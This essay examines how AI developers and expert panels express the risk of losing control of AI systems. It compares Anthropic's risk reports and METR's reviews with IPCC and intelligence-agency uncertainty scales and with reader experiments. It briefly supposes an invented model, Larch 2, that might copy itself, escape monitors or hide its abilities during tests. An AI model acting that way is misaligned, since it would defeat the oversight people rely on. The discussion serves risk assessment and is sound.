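Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases. The February report, for instance, supports its conclusion about sabotage by AI models with four main claims and examines eight ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. But it describes the level of risk with a word rather than a numerical limit. Anthropic used similar wording in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) and in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

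| Anthropic's assessment | Main subject | Risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Risk update, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic's models up to mid-July | Low |

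A reader can see that the risk has gone up but not by how much. The February report's summary attaches no probabilities to its ratings, so "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. The report could have given a figure for "very low", as it does elsewhere for a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, which it says could be a proportional rise of 50 per cent or more.

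*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, explains the pilot's rating by quoting Anthropic's statement that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. This describes the event in more detail, but "significant" is no easier to turn into a probability than "very low".

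Undefined words are also hard to compare between reports. The February report's table rates the risk from automated research as "very low", but the summary beneath it describes the risks as "low" for every threat. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the later report, says that this risk "stays at" low, although the February table rated it "very low". In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its safety document for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low". Without definitions, readers could not tell how large this correction was.

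The reason for the August increase makes the ratings even harder to interpret. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the move from "very low" to "low" reflected "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had become less sure of its argument, so it raised its risk rating. That can be logical, since in the one-in-a-million example, raising the chance of a flawed argument from 1 to 5 per cent raises the overall risk from 11 to about 51 in a million. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether Anthropic found new evidence of danger or lost some of its evidence of safety.

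External reviews help here because they assess a conclusion separately from the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, though a few weeks of use provide limited evidence about rare failures. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. Readers should therefore not rely on Anthropic's argument to show that the risk was very low, although this doesn't mean that the risk was high.

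Such reviews are not automatic. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so.

### What rules and proposed standards ask for

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks them to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, including loss of control. They must also decide in advance what risk they will accept, with a safety margin for uncertainty, which is close to what a safety engineer would want. But they can express their estimates in words, numbers or both.

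Navaie argues that a developer could comply fully with the Code and still produce poorly documented safety research. He proposes a stricter code of eight principles for alignment research, on matters such as openness, independent checks and attempts to break a result. The principles are meant to let outsiders examine and challenge a safety claim. They are not meant to certify that a system is safe, because he thinks no finite set of tests could do that for a general-purpose system.

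Under the principle on uncertainty, researchers should keep a register of their assumptions, known unknowns and the ways the system could fail, and update it as evidence comes in. They should also state the remaining risk, say what evidence would prove them wrong and, where possible, test how far the result depends on their assumptions. Exploratory research would need only a simple register, while claims that justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. If Anthropic had listed the assumption that the filters run on every conversation in such a register, somebody might have checked it sooner.

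Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers against the principles, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met). All eight scored 0 for uncertainty. He writes that independent verification also scored near zero, but its average in his table is about 0.6, so the result for uncertainty is much clearer. A second person scored three of the papers and gave the same mark 83 per cent of the time.

The audit is too small to describe the field. Navaie chose the papers himself, and they date from 2017 to 2023, before companies published the risk reports that most need an uncertainty register. Several present training methods and were never meant to justify a release. The audit does show that influential papers could omit a structured account of uncertainty, but a sample of recent risk reports would better show whether developers still omit one.

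### The running example as a bounded claim

A safety case for the whole running example would have to cover every AI system in the world up to 2030, and no developer could write one. A developer can make a claim about its own model. An imaginary company might write this about a model called Larch 2, with invented figures:

> The probability that Larch 2 operates outside anyone's control by the end of 2030, and that regaining control is impossible or involves more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is below 1 in 1,000. We assume that Larch 2 runs only on our servers unless it escapes, and that monitors check all its activity. The claim does not cover later or retrained versions. We argue that Larch 2 cannot keep copies of itself running without human help, and that our monitors would catch it trying. If this argument is sound, the risk is below 1 in 10,000. We think there is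 a 5 per cent chance that it is unsound, in which case the risk could be as high as 1 in 100. Our main remaining doubt is that Larch 2 may have hidden its abilities during tests. Two outside teams tried to refute the argument, and we have published their objections and our replies. We will withdraw the claim if we find activity that the monitors missed, or if Larch 2 passes a copying test that it has so far failed.

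The overall risk is at most (0.0001 × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05), or about 6 in 10,000, so the stated limit of 1 in 1,000 leaves some room for error. If the company had published only "below 1 in 10,000", it would have left out most of the risk its own figures allow.

A regulator deciding whether to allow the release can compare the limit in this statement with the risk it is willing to tolerate, send inspectors to check the monitors, and ask the outside teams whether the 5 per cent is too low. The statement is less useful to a minister deciding whether to fund the £100 million programme, because it covers only Larch 2. If Larch 2 were the only dangerous model, its limit of 0.1 per cent would show that the programme was not worth funding, since the threshold is 0.4 per cent. But four models with the same limit could together pose a risk of up to 0.4 per cent, and some developers may not have published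 a limit.

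## Whether confidence can be kept apart from likelihood

The imaginary company behind Larch 2 was unsure whether its model would escape and whether its own safety argument was sound. It still gave a single figure of at most about 6 in 10,000, because it could count its doubts about the argument as part of the risk. If every doubt can be included in the probability this way, it isn't obvious what a separate confidence rating would add.

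### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence comes in. On the strict version of this view, a decision-maker needs one probability for each outcome, however little they know, and should choose the action with the best expected result. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) quotes the philosopher John Broome, who tells climate policymakers without firm probabilities to "do your best with probabilities and values".

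Under strict Bayesian theory, a confidence rating is useless to someone making a single bet. A person who gives heads a 50 per cent chance on both a well-tested coin and an untested one should pay the same to bet on either. Many people would rather bet on the tested coin. Bradley and colleagues think this preference is reasonable, but strict Bayesian theory rules it out.

Confidence is useful when a decision-maker can learn something before deciding. Suppose two engineers each think there is a 2.5 per cent chance that a monitor will miss an AI system's next attempt to escape. One has seen the monitor miss 25 attempts out of 1,000, and the other is mostly guessing. We can describe each engineer's belief with a beta distribution, which has parameters *a* and *b* and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each new miss adds 1 to *a*, and each catch adds 1 to *b*.

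| | Engineer with records | Engineer who is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 25 and 975 | 1 and 39 |
| Estimated chance of a miss | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Estimate after one miss | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| Estimate after 40 catches and no misses | 2.4% | 1.3% |

If the company has to replace any monitor with a miss rate above 4 per cent, one miss would change the second engineer's recommendation but not the first's, so the second engineer should ask for more tests. Even a strict Bayesian can use confidence to describe how far new evidence would move an estimate.

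The philosopher Eric Winsberg suggests understanding the IPCC's confidence levels roughly as judgements of how stable a probability will be as new evidence arrives. Harris (2021), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, doubts that this works in general. Bayesians usually illustrate the idea with cases like coin tosses, where beliefs about the next toss are based on beliefs about an objective chance. A loss of control over AI is a one-off event with no obvious objective chance.

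Harris is right that coins are an easy case, but a researcher can still say how new evidence would change their estimate for a one-off event. Suppose someone puts the running example at 2.5 per cent and would raise that to 12 per cent if a leading model kept copies of itself running without permission within a year. If they think there is a 10 per cent chance of that happening, they should lower their estimate to about 1.4 per cent if it doesn't, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, has to be 2.5. A colleague who also says 2.5 per cent might move only to 3 per cent if it happens and 2.4 if it doesn't. (All these figures are invented.) A minister would learn more from either account than from the words "low confidence".

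### Two readings of the IPCC's guidance

IPCC authors disagree about what a confidence level measures. Some treat confidence as a step towards assigning a likelihood. They judge the evidence for a finding and, if it is good enough, give a probability, which more or less replaces the confidence level. Others use confidence to rate the likelihood statement itself, so "very unlikely (medium confidence)" means they have medium confidence that the probability is below 10 per cent.

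The 2010 guidance note seems to favour the first reading, because it tells authors to assess confidence first and normally to add a likelihood only when confidence is high. But IPCC reports often attach confidence to a likelihood, as Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*. In 2013, for instance, the panel expressed high confidence that climate sensitivity was "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5°C.

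Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, argues that even a charitable interpretation of the framework has three substantial conceptual problems. Wüthrich calls the two readings "substitutional" and "non-substitutional". On the substitutional reading, both scales measure how strongly the authors believe a finding. "Very high confidence" and "very likely" then mean almost the same thing, and authors use the second when they have numbers. On the non-substitutional reading, a likelihood term reports the result of a model or statistical study, while confidence is the authors' judgement of the finding. If a crude model gave an outcome a 95 per cent probability, the authors could still have low confidence in that finding.

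Janzwood interviewed 14 people, mostly authors, who had worked on two IPCC special reports, and found that most leaned towards the non-substitutional reading. One author instead said that "very confident" and "very likely" represented similar levels of trust. Most found the distinction confusing, and they disagreed about whether to use both scales in one statement. One team reported its glacier projections with "medium confidence" and no likelihood because its models were fairly simple, but admitted that it had not done this consistently. Only two of the 14 had worked on the IPCC's physical-science reports, which use likelihood terms most, so the interviews may not represent the authors who face the problem most often.

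Janzwood also counted the uncertainty terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019. Confidence terms made up 79, 94 and 98.5 per cent of those in the summaries for policymakers. Ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but almost disappeared from the summaries, as did expressions of low certainty. Report authors explained that space was short and that governments would ask why the summaries included low-confidence findings. If an AI panel rated the running example "limited evidence, low agreement", the claim might therefore never reach the summary, which is the only part many ministers would read.

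A larger survey suggests that even IPCC authors let confidence affect the probability they attach to a word. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, emailed a survey to experts working on the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, and 346 opened it, though many skipped questions. The experts saw "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high or medium confidence, and gave the range of probabilities they thought each combination represented. They did this for the phrases alone and for sentences from IPCC reports.

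When the phrase included "medium confidence", the experts gave wider ranges, and both ends moved towards 50 per cent. Half of the ranges for "likely" with high confidence fell within the official limits of 66 to 100 per cent, but only 18 per cent did with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the shares were 42 and 20 per cent. Some of that drop is unavoidable because a wider range is less likely to fit inside fixed limits. These experts write the reports themselves, so other readers will probably do no better.

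Authors also adjust likelihoods to allow for their doubts. Harris describes a warming projection in the IPCC's 2013 report whose range was the middle 90 per cent of model results. Under the official scale, the authors could have called that range "very likely", but they called it "likely" because they did not fully trust the models. A reader who lowers the probability again because of a "medium confidence" label may count the same doubt twice.

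The non-substitutional reading is even harder to apply to AI. IPCC authors can often report a probability that somebody else calculated. For an estimate of human-caused warming, they took the smallest range that covered the results of three studies, some Bayesian and some not, and called it "likely". Dethier concludes that the IPCC's likelihood terms are not simply its authors' credences. Alignment researchers have no comparable calculations for the running example, so the same experts would produce both the probability and the doubts about it from the same evidence.

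### A range for each level of confidence

Bradley and colleagues propose a way to keep the two apart, using a decision model that one of them, Brian Hill, had developed earlier. Experts begin with a narrow range of probabilities that they consider most plausible. They then widen it in steps, so that each range contains the one before:

L₀ ⊂ L₁ ⊂ L₂

They have the least confidence in L₀ and the most in L₂. Similarly, when guessing a stranger's age, anyone can be more confident in "between 20 and 60" than in "between 35 and 40".

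The stakes determine which range to use. Riding a bus without a ticket and building a nuclear power station near a town both involve a small, uncertain chance of a bad outcome. If every gain and loss from the power station were 100,000 times as large as those from the bus ride, an ordinary expected-value calculation would give the same answer for both. Hill's model allows people to demand more confidence before they build the power station.

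The table below shows illustrative ranges that a panel might give for the running example. The last column again assumes a loss of £50 billion and a programme that halves its probability. It also assumes a cautious minister who compares the worst expected result of each option within the range, a rule known as maximin expected utility. This minister would pay at most half the highest probability multiplied by £50 billion.

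| Confidence | Probability of losing control by the end of 2030 | Narrowest IPCC term that covers it | Most the minister would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5–3% | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) | £750 million |
| Medium | 0.1–10% | Very unlikely (0–10%) | £2.5 billion |
| High | 0.01–30% | Unlikely (0–33%) | £7.5 billion |

A programme that costs £1 billion fails on the narrow range but passes on the other two. Demanding more confidence leads the minister to spend more, because at high confidence the minister cannot rule out a probability of 30 per cent, and this rule depends only on the worst case. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that maximin is arguably too cautious and mention less cautious rules. If the minister gave equal weight to the best and worst cases, the medium-confidence range would justify spending about £1.3 billion.

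A panel could also report more than one range:

> By the end of 2030, it is unlikely (high confidence), and very unlikely (medium confidence), that AI systems will operate outside anyone's control and regaining control will be extremely costly or impossible.

Under the 2010 procedure, the panel stopped at "limited evidence, low agreement" before it considered any probability. If it rates probability statements directly, it may be able to support "unlikely" but not "extremely unlikely". Bradley and colleagues recommend reporting the same outcome at more than one level of confidence where the evidence allows, and had found no examples of this in IPCC reports. They argue that authors who choose only one level are partly deciding how cautious to be, which is a value judgement that belongs to policymakers.

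The nested ranges also explain why two of the IPCC's 2013 findings are consistent, though they seem to conflict. The panel had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which leaves a probability of at most 34 per cent for all other values, including those above 6°C. It had only medium confidence that values above 6°C were very unlikely, meaning that their probability was at most 10 per cent. The panel could be more confident in the 34 per cent limit because it is less strict.

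Kause and colleagues note that their results seem to conflict with this approach, since experts in the survey gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high. But the two may be compatible, because in the model the evidence stays the same and experts become more confident by giving a wider range. The survey instead kept the likelihood word the same and lowered the confidence. Experts could reasonably have taken the lower confidence as a sign of weaker evidence and widened their ranges to reflect it.

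A more serious problem is that one panel's "high confidence" may be another's "medium". Bradley and colleagues admit that their proposal needs a common scale for confidence, something like the standard metre in Paris, and that nobody has developed one.

### Harris's objection

In *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, Harris argues that the IPCC could not apply the model coherently, because no possible source of the probabilities in the ranges is adequate.

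The likelihood ranges could be estimates of an objective chance, like the bias of a coin. Confidence would then be the experts' credence that the true chance lies in the range. Harris accepts that this is coherent, but uncertainty about climate sensitivity comes mostly from lack of knowledge, not from chance. Uncertainty in the running example also comes mostly from lack of knowledge.

The probabilities could instead be credences based on all the available evidence. Every range would then rest on the same evidence, so Harris asks how the weight of evidence could justify more confidence in one range than in another. Harris also knows of no principled way to rank credences that are all consistent with the evidence. For most climate quantities, scientists have not worked out what those credences would be.

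Finally, experts could take probability distributions from published studies and sort them by plausibility. Each study uses only some of the evidence, so its distribution doesn't represent anyone's considered belief. Harris thinks sorting them would produce "arbitrary numerical ranges".

A reviewer of Harris's paper suggested treating each study as an imperfect expert and using confidence to show which experts seem most reliable. Harris replied that a distribution that leaves out most of the evidence is not an expert's opinion. This objection is weaker for AI, because members of a panel can each give a credence based on everything they know.

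Defenders of the model also have a good answer to the point about evidence. A wider range claims less, so the same evidence can justify more confidence in it. But defenders still have to decide where each range should end. A panel could adopt a rule, for example that its high-confidence range must include every member's best guess, which would mean 0.01 to 30 per cent in the illustrative panel of twenty experts. Readers could check that the panel had followed the rule, though the experts might all be wrong. The panel could instead ask its members for 50 and 90 per cent ranges, but then confidence would be a number too, and a strict Bayesian would ask why the panel didn't combine everything into one probability.

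### The American rule against mixing them

US intelligence analysts have to keep the two ratings in separate sentences. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets this rule in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, analysts may not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They must also explain the basis for their uncertainty. (The directive has its own likelihood scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent, so a panel that borrows the rule should be careful about borrowing the words.)

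A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, made public in 2024, traces the rule that analysts state confidence and likelihood separately to complaints from senior officials, who found combined statements confusing. In 2013 a deputy director told analysts working on the president's daily briefing to separate the two, and the 2015 directive extended this to all the agencies. According to the paper, the confusion continued. Agencies defined confidence differently, and the factors that affect confidence also affect probability. The paper calls the two judgements "separate but not separable".

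The paper uses the example of Sylvania invading the fictional country of Freedonia. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in this. The paper considers it nonsensical to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and then express low confidence, since such weak evidence can't justify being almost certain.

The same problem arises when someone says that an AI failure is "exceptionally unlikely" but has low confidence in that judgement. Suppose a panel thinks the true figure is either 0.01 per cent or 30 per cent. Its overall probability is below 1 per cent only if it thinks the higher figure has less than about a 3.3 per cent chance of being right. A panel that is about 97 per cent sure the higher figure is wrong can hardly claim low confidence. If its confidence really is low, it should probably raise its estimate.

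Following the American rule, a panel might write:

> We estimate a probability of about 2.5 per cent that, by the end of 2030, AI systems will be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control will be extremely costly or impossible. We have low confidence in this figure because laboratory tests cover only parts of the failure and we disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The second sentence has room for reasons, unlike a label in brackets. But a journalist can easily quote the first sentence and leave out the second. The panel could reduce that risk by putting a range next to the number in the first sentence and giving the reasons in the second.

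### What a writer loses by giving only one

Harris describes someone who has medium confidence that a coin is very likely to land heads. If they follow the 2010 guidance and leave out the likelihood, they can say only that they have medium confidence that the coin will land heads. This omits their finding, which is that the coin is heavily biased. The IPCC has published statements that omit likelihood in this way. In 2013 it estimated with "low confidence" that thawing permafrost would release 50 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon this century under high emissions. Readers could not tell whether the IPCC thought the true figure was likely or virtually certain to fall in that range.

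Similarly, "we have low confidence that AI systems will escape human control by 2030" could come from a researcher who puts the probability at 0.1 per cent or from one who puts it at 40 per cent. A minister considering the £100 million programme, which is worth funding if the probability is above 0.4 per cent, would not know whether the researcher's estimate was above or below that threshold.

A minister given only "2.5 per cent" can still make that decision. But if a model escapes from a test the following month, the minister won't know whether to raise the figure to 2.6 or 12. Leaving out the confidence rating may do little harm when nobody can postpone or revise the decision. Governments can postpone or revise most decisions about AI before 2030, however, since they can commission tests and change the rules as the results come in.

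## What numbers readers attach to probability words

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he and his colleagues had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His answer jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

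Kent then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 80. They had agreed on the sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the chance of a war. Other phrases caused the same problem. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's article, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

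Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, drew up a scale to fix this. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. So they started again from the numbers and kept five bands.

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
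| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

A 15 per cent chance falls between the two lowest bands, and a 1 per cent chance falls below both. Kent also wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". An AI panel that rates its evidence as limited and its agreement as low could use "possible" this way. But readers would have to know the rule, and Kent admitted that in ordinary speech the word often means a fairly low probability.

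Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that many readers will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent conceded the point and gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Experiments on readers have since largely supported their argument.

### Readers of IPCC sentences

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how well people understand the IPCC's likelihood terms. They gave 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered, to 223 people from the University of Illinois community, about 60 per cent of whom were students. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought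 the authors could have meant. Some participants saw no definitions, some could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each term.

The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as below 10. Among participants who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median best estimates were 86 per cent for "very likely" and 33 per cent for "very unlikely". Without the IPCC's table of definitions, only 3 per cent gave a whole range inside the official limits for "very likely", and 5 per cent for "very unlikely". With the table, the shares were still only 6 and 7.5 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of these participants put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, for example by giving "very unlikely" a higher probability than "unlikely".

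Some of the sentences were awkward, such as one that called it very unlikely that heatwaves would not become more frequent, and a reader could easily lose track of the negatives. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term, so clumsy wording is probably not the main explanation.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a much larger survey that he and his colleagues published in 2014. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences and again gave a best estimate with lower and upper limits. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the sentences either with the IPCC's table available or with the range printed beside each term. These are the shares of best estimates that fell inside the official range:

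| Term | Official range | Table available | Range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean about 70 per cent. Readers seem to misjudge the low end of the scale even more. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that in Budescu's research members of the public, on average, took "very likely" to mean 62 per cent and "very unlikely" to mean 41 per cent. These averages are 21 points apart, whereas the official ranges are at least 80 points apart.

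### Why the pull towards 50 per cent matters most for small risks

Part of the explanation is that careless or confused answers raise the average. If authors mean 5 per cent, a reader can guess at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. People also often say "50 per cent" to mean they have no idea.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, studied how 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States interpreted forecasts that used NATO's scale for intelligence reports. The scale defines "unlikely" as 10 to 40 per cent and "likely" as 60 to 90 per cent. Each participant saw the scale and then read one forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. When the forecast used only a word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50 per cent, and 23 per cent of participants answered exactly 50, compared with 3 per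 cent when the forecast used only a numerical range.

Participants read a forecast either that half of the civilians would survive or that half would die, and the word "half" may have made some of them think of 50 per cent. But it can't explain the difference between the formats, because people who saw numbers also read "half". About one in ten of those who saw only a probability word answered 50 per cent and gave no range. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people can't turn probability words into numbers.

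An average can hide wide disagreement among readers. If seven readers in ten take a probability word to mean 1 per cent and the other three take it to mean 50 per cent, the average is about 16 per cent, although none of them has that number in mind.

An error of 15 points does much more harm near the bottom of the scale than near the top. In the earlier example of a £50 billion disaster and a programme that would halve its probability, a minister who hears 80 per cent when the panel means 95 will value the programme at £20 billion instead of £23.75 billion. If the panel means 1 per cent and the minister hears 16, the minister will value it at £4 billion instead of £250 million.

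Budescu's surveys of IPCC sentences did not test "exceptionally unlikely", the IPCC's term for 0 to 1 per cent. Evidence from medicine suggests that readers would take it to mean a higher probability. In a systematic review, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "rare" to mean a risk of 10 per cent on average, though European medicine leaflets use the word for side effects that affect up to 1 in 1,000 people.

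A minister who overestimates the risk and later learns that the panel meant 1 per cent may discount its next warning. That is a reason to avoid overestimates, even for a researcher who may not mind them because they think the public is too relaxed about AI. The word "unlikely" can also make a danger seem not worth attention, whatever number the reader attaches to it.

### Tables, brackets and numbers alone

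*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of giving readers the definitions of probability words. The 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read statements from US intelligence reports that used the likelihood scale in Directive 203. One group saw only the words. Other groups could click a link to a table, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside it.

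Wintle and colleagues measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one, as a share of the total span of the two ranges. If someone gives 1 to 15 per cent for a term that officially means 5 to 20, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53 per cent. The average overlap was 32 per cent for words alone, 39 with the table, 40 with the mouse-over note and 66 with brackets.

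The table did badly partly because people ignored it. Only 47 per cent of those who had the link clicked it, typically for just two of the eight statements. Even those who clicked averaged only 44 per cent overlap. In Budescu's 2014 survey, according to Wintle and colleagues, participants opened the table about one time in eight. If an AI panel defines its terms in an appendix, most readers will probably never see the definitions.

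Mandel and Irwin also tested numerical ranges without words. The table below shows the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range in their work and in the other experiments, including a 2012 survey by Budescu's group that Wintle and colleagues describe.

| Study | Word alone | Word, with a table elsewhere | Word with its range beside it | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu's 2012 survey, IPCC scale | 21% | 19% | 30% | not tested |
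| Budescu's 2014 survey, IPCC scale | not tested | 27% | 40% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues, US intelligence scale | 59% | 64% | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin, NATO scale | not tested | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the scales, statements and participants differed. Within each row, though, results were 11 to 29 points higher when the range appeared beside the word than when it appeared in a separate table. This supports the proposal to put numbers in brackets in AI safety writing. But in Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people did just as well with the range alone as with the word and range together.

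Adding a probability word to a number may make readers' estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment in which people read about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some saw a word such as "common" together with "up to 1 in 10", and others saw only the number. Both groups tended to overestimate the risk, but those who also saw the word overestimated it far more.

A range in brackets can also mislead readers about how confident a panel is. In "extremely unlikely (0–5%)", the range defines the phrase, but a reader may take it for the panel's uncertainty. A panel that thinks anything from 0.3 to 8 per cent is plausible would then seem more certain than it is. Budescu would let authors replace the default range with a narrower one when the evidence allows, and readers seem to notice the difference. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges beside "very likely"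 gave their own ranges about 11 points wide, compared with 23 for those who saw the standard range. Mandel and Irwin would drop the words, so that a range could only describe the panel's uncertainty about the event.

The format of a probability also affects how readers interpret it. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that readers stay closer to the intended meaning of "unlikely" when they see "0–33%" than when they see "<33%". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the order of word and number matters too. When people had to describe an outcome that matched "unlikely (20% chance)", many chose extreme outcomes that might never happen. With "20% chance (unlikely)", answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. A panel that wants to keep the words should probably put the number first.

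Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, redefined the terms using the numbers that more than 300 Americans attached to them. One of their methods defined "very likely" as 65 to 100 per cent and "very unlikely" as 0 to 15 per cent. The new ranges contained between 41 and 50 per cent of British and Australian readers' estimates, depending on the sample and method, compared with about 26 per cent for the IPCC's ranges.

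Some of that gain must come from the wider ranges. "Very likely" now covers 35 percentage points instead of 10, so more answers will fall inside it even if nobody understands the term better. The change would make the risks of unseen AI failures harder to communicate, because "very unlikely" would cover both a 14 per cent risk and a 1 in 1,000 risk.

### Where numbers mislead

The experiments on IPCC sentences provide little evidence about how people handle very small risks. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues used a slider 11.5 centimetres long, on which 1 per cent took up about a millimetre. A risk of 1 in 1,000 took up about a tenth of a millimetre, which was too little for anyone to select reliably.

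Small fractions are easy to misread. The imaginary developer of Larch 2 quoted risks of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and a hurried reader could mistake 1 in 10,000 for the biggest risk because it contains the biggest number. The developer could avoid this by writing 10 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000 and 100 in 10,000.

A scale of defined words doesn't seem to help people who are bad with numbers, although organisations sometimes cite such people as a reason to use words. Mandel and Irwin found that less numerate participants were also worse at matching NATO's official ranges. Numbers can still be ambiguous. "10 per cent" might mean exactly 10, roughly 10 or at least 10, and people tend to interpret a numerical range in a way that fits what they already believe.

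Rounding helps avoid false precision. A panel that got 2.4 per cent by multiplying four guesses could write "about 2 per cent" or "roughly 1 in 50" and lose very little information.

Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit at first resisted using numbers, especially percentages, because readers might think they had calculated them scientifically. Wintle and colleagues describe how, between 2004 and 2011, the unit instead wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts got used to this, and the numbers drew more attention to their judgements. Tenths are too coarse for most of the AI failures discussed here, since the scale has nothing between 0/10 and 1/10.

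Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide nuclear material it didn't yet have among weapons that didn't yet exist. The office printed a warning across the tables in red in case somebody separated them from the caveats. An AI panel could similarly put its main caveat inside the chart or table that journalists are most likely to copy.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

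Experts may worry that people will stop listening if they admit how little they know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and another on the BBC News website with 1,531, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first online experiment, 1,122 people read a statistic, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a minimum and maximum. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

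Compared with stating no uncertainty, the verbal statement reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The numerical range had no significant effect on either. A second experiment found the same pattern for trust in the number, but neither format significantly reduced trust in the source.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used an estimate that about 17 per cent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, with a range of 10 to 34 per cent. Giving the range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the people who produced it, while saying only that the number was uncertain could reduce both. In a second study, of 2,309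 people in the UK, numerical ranges also had little effect on trust in projections of future deaths, which are closer to forecasts about AI. But Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

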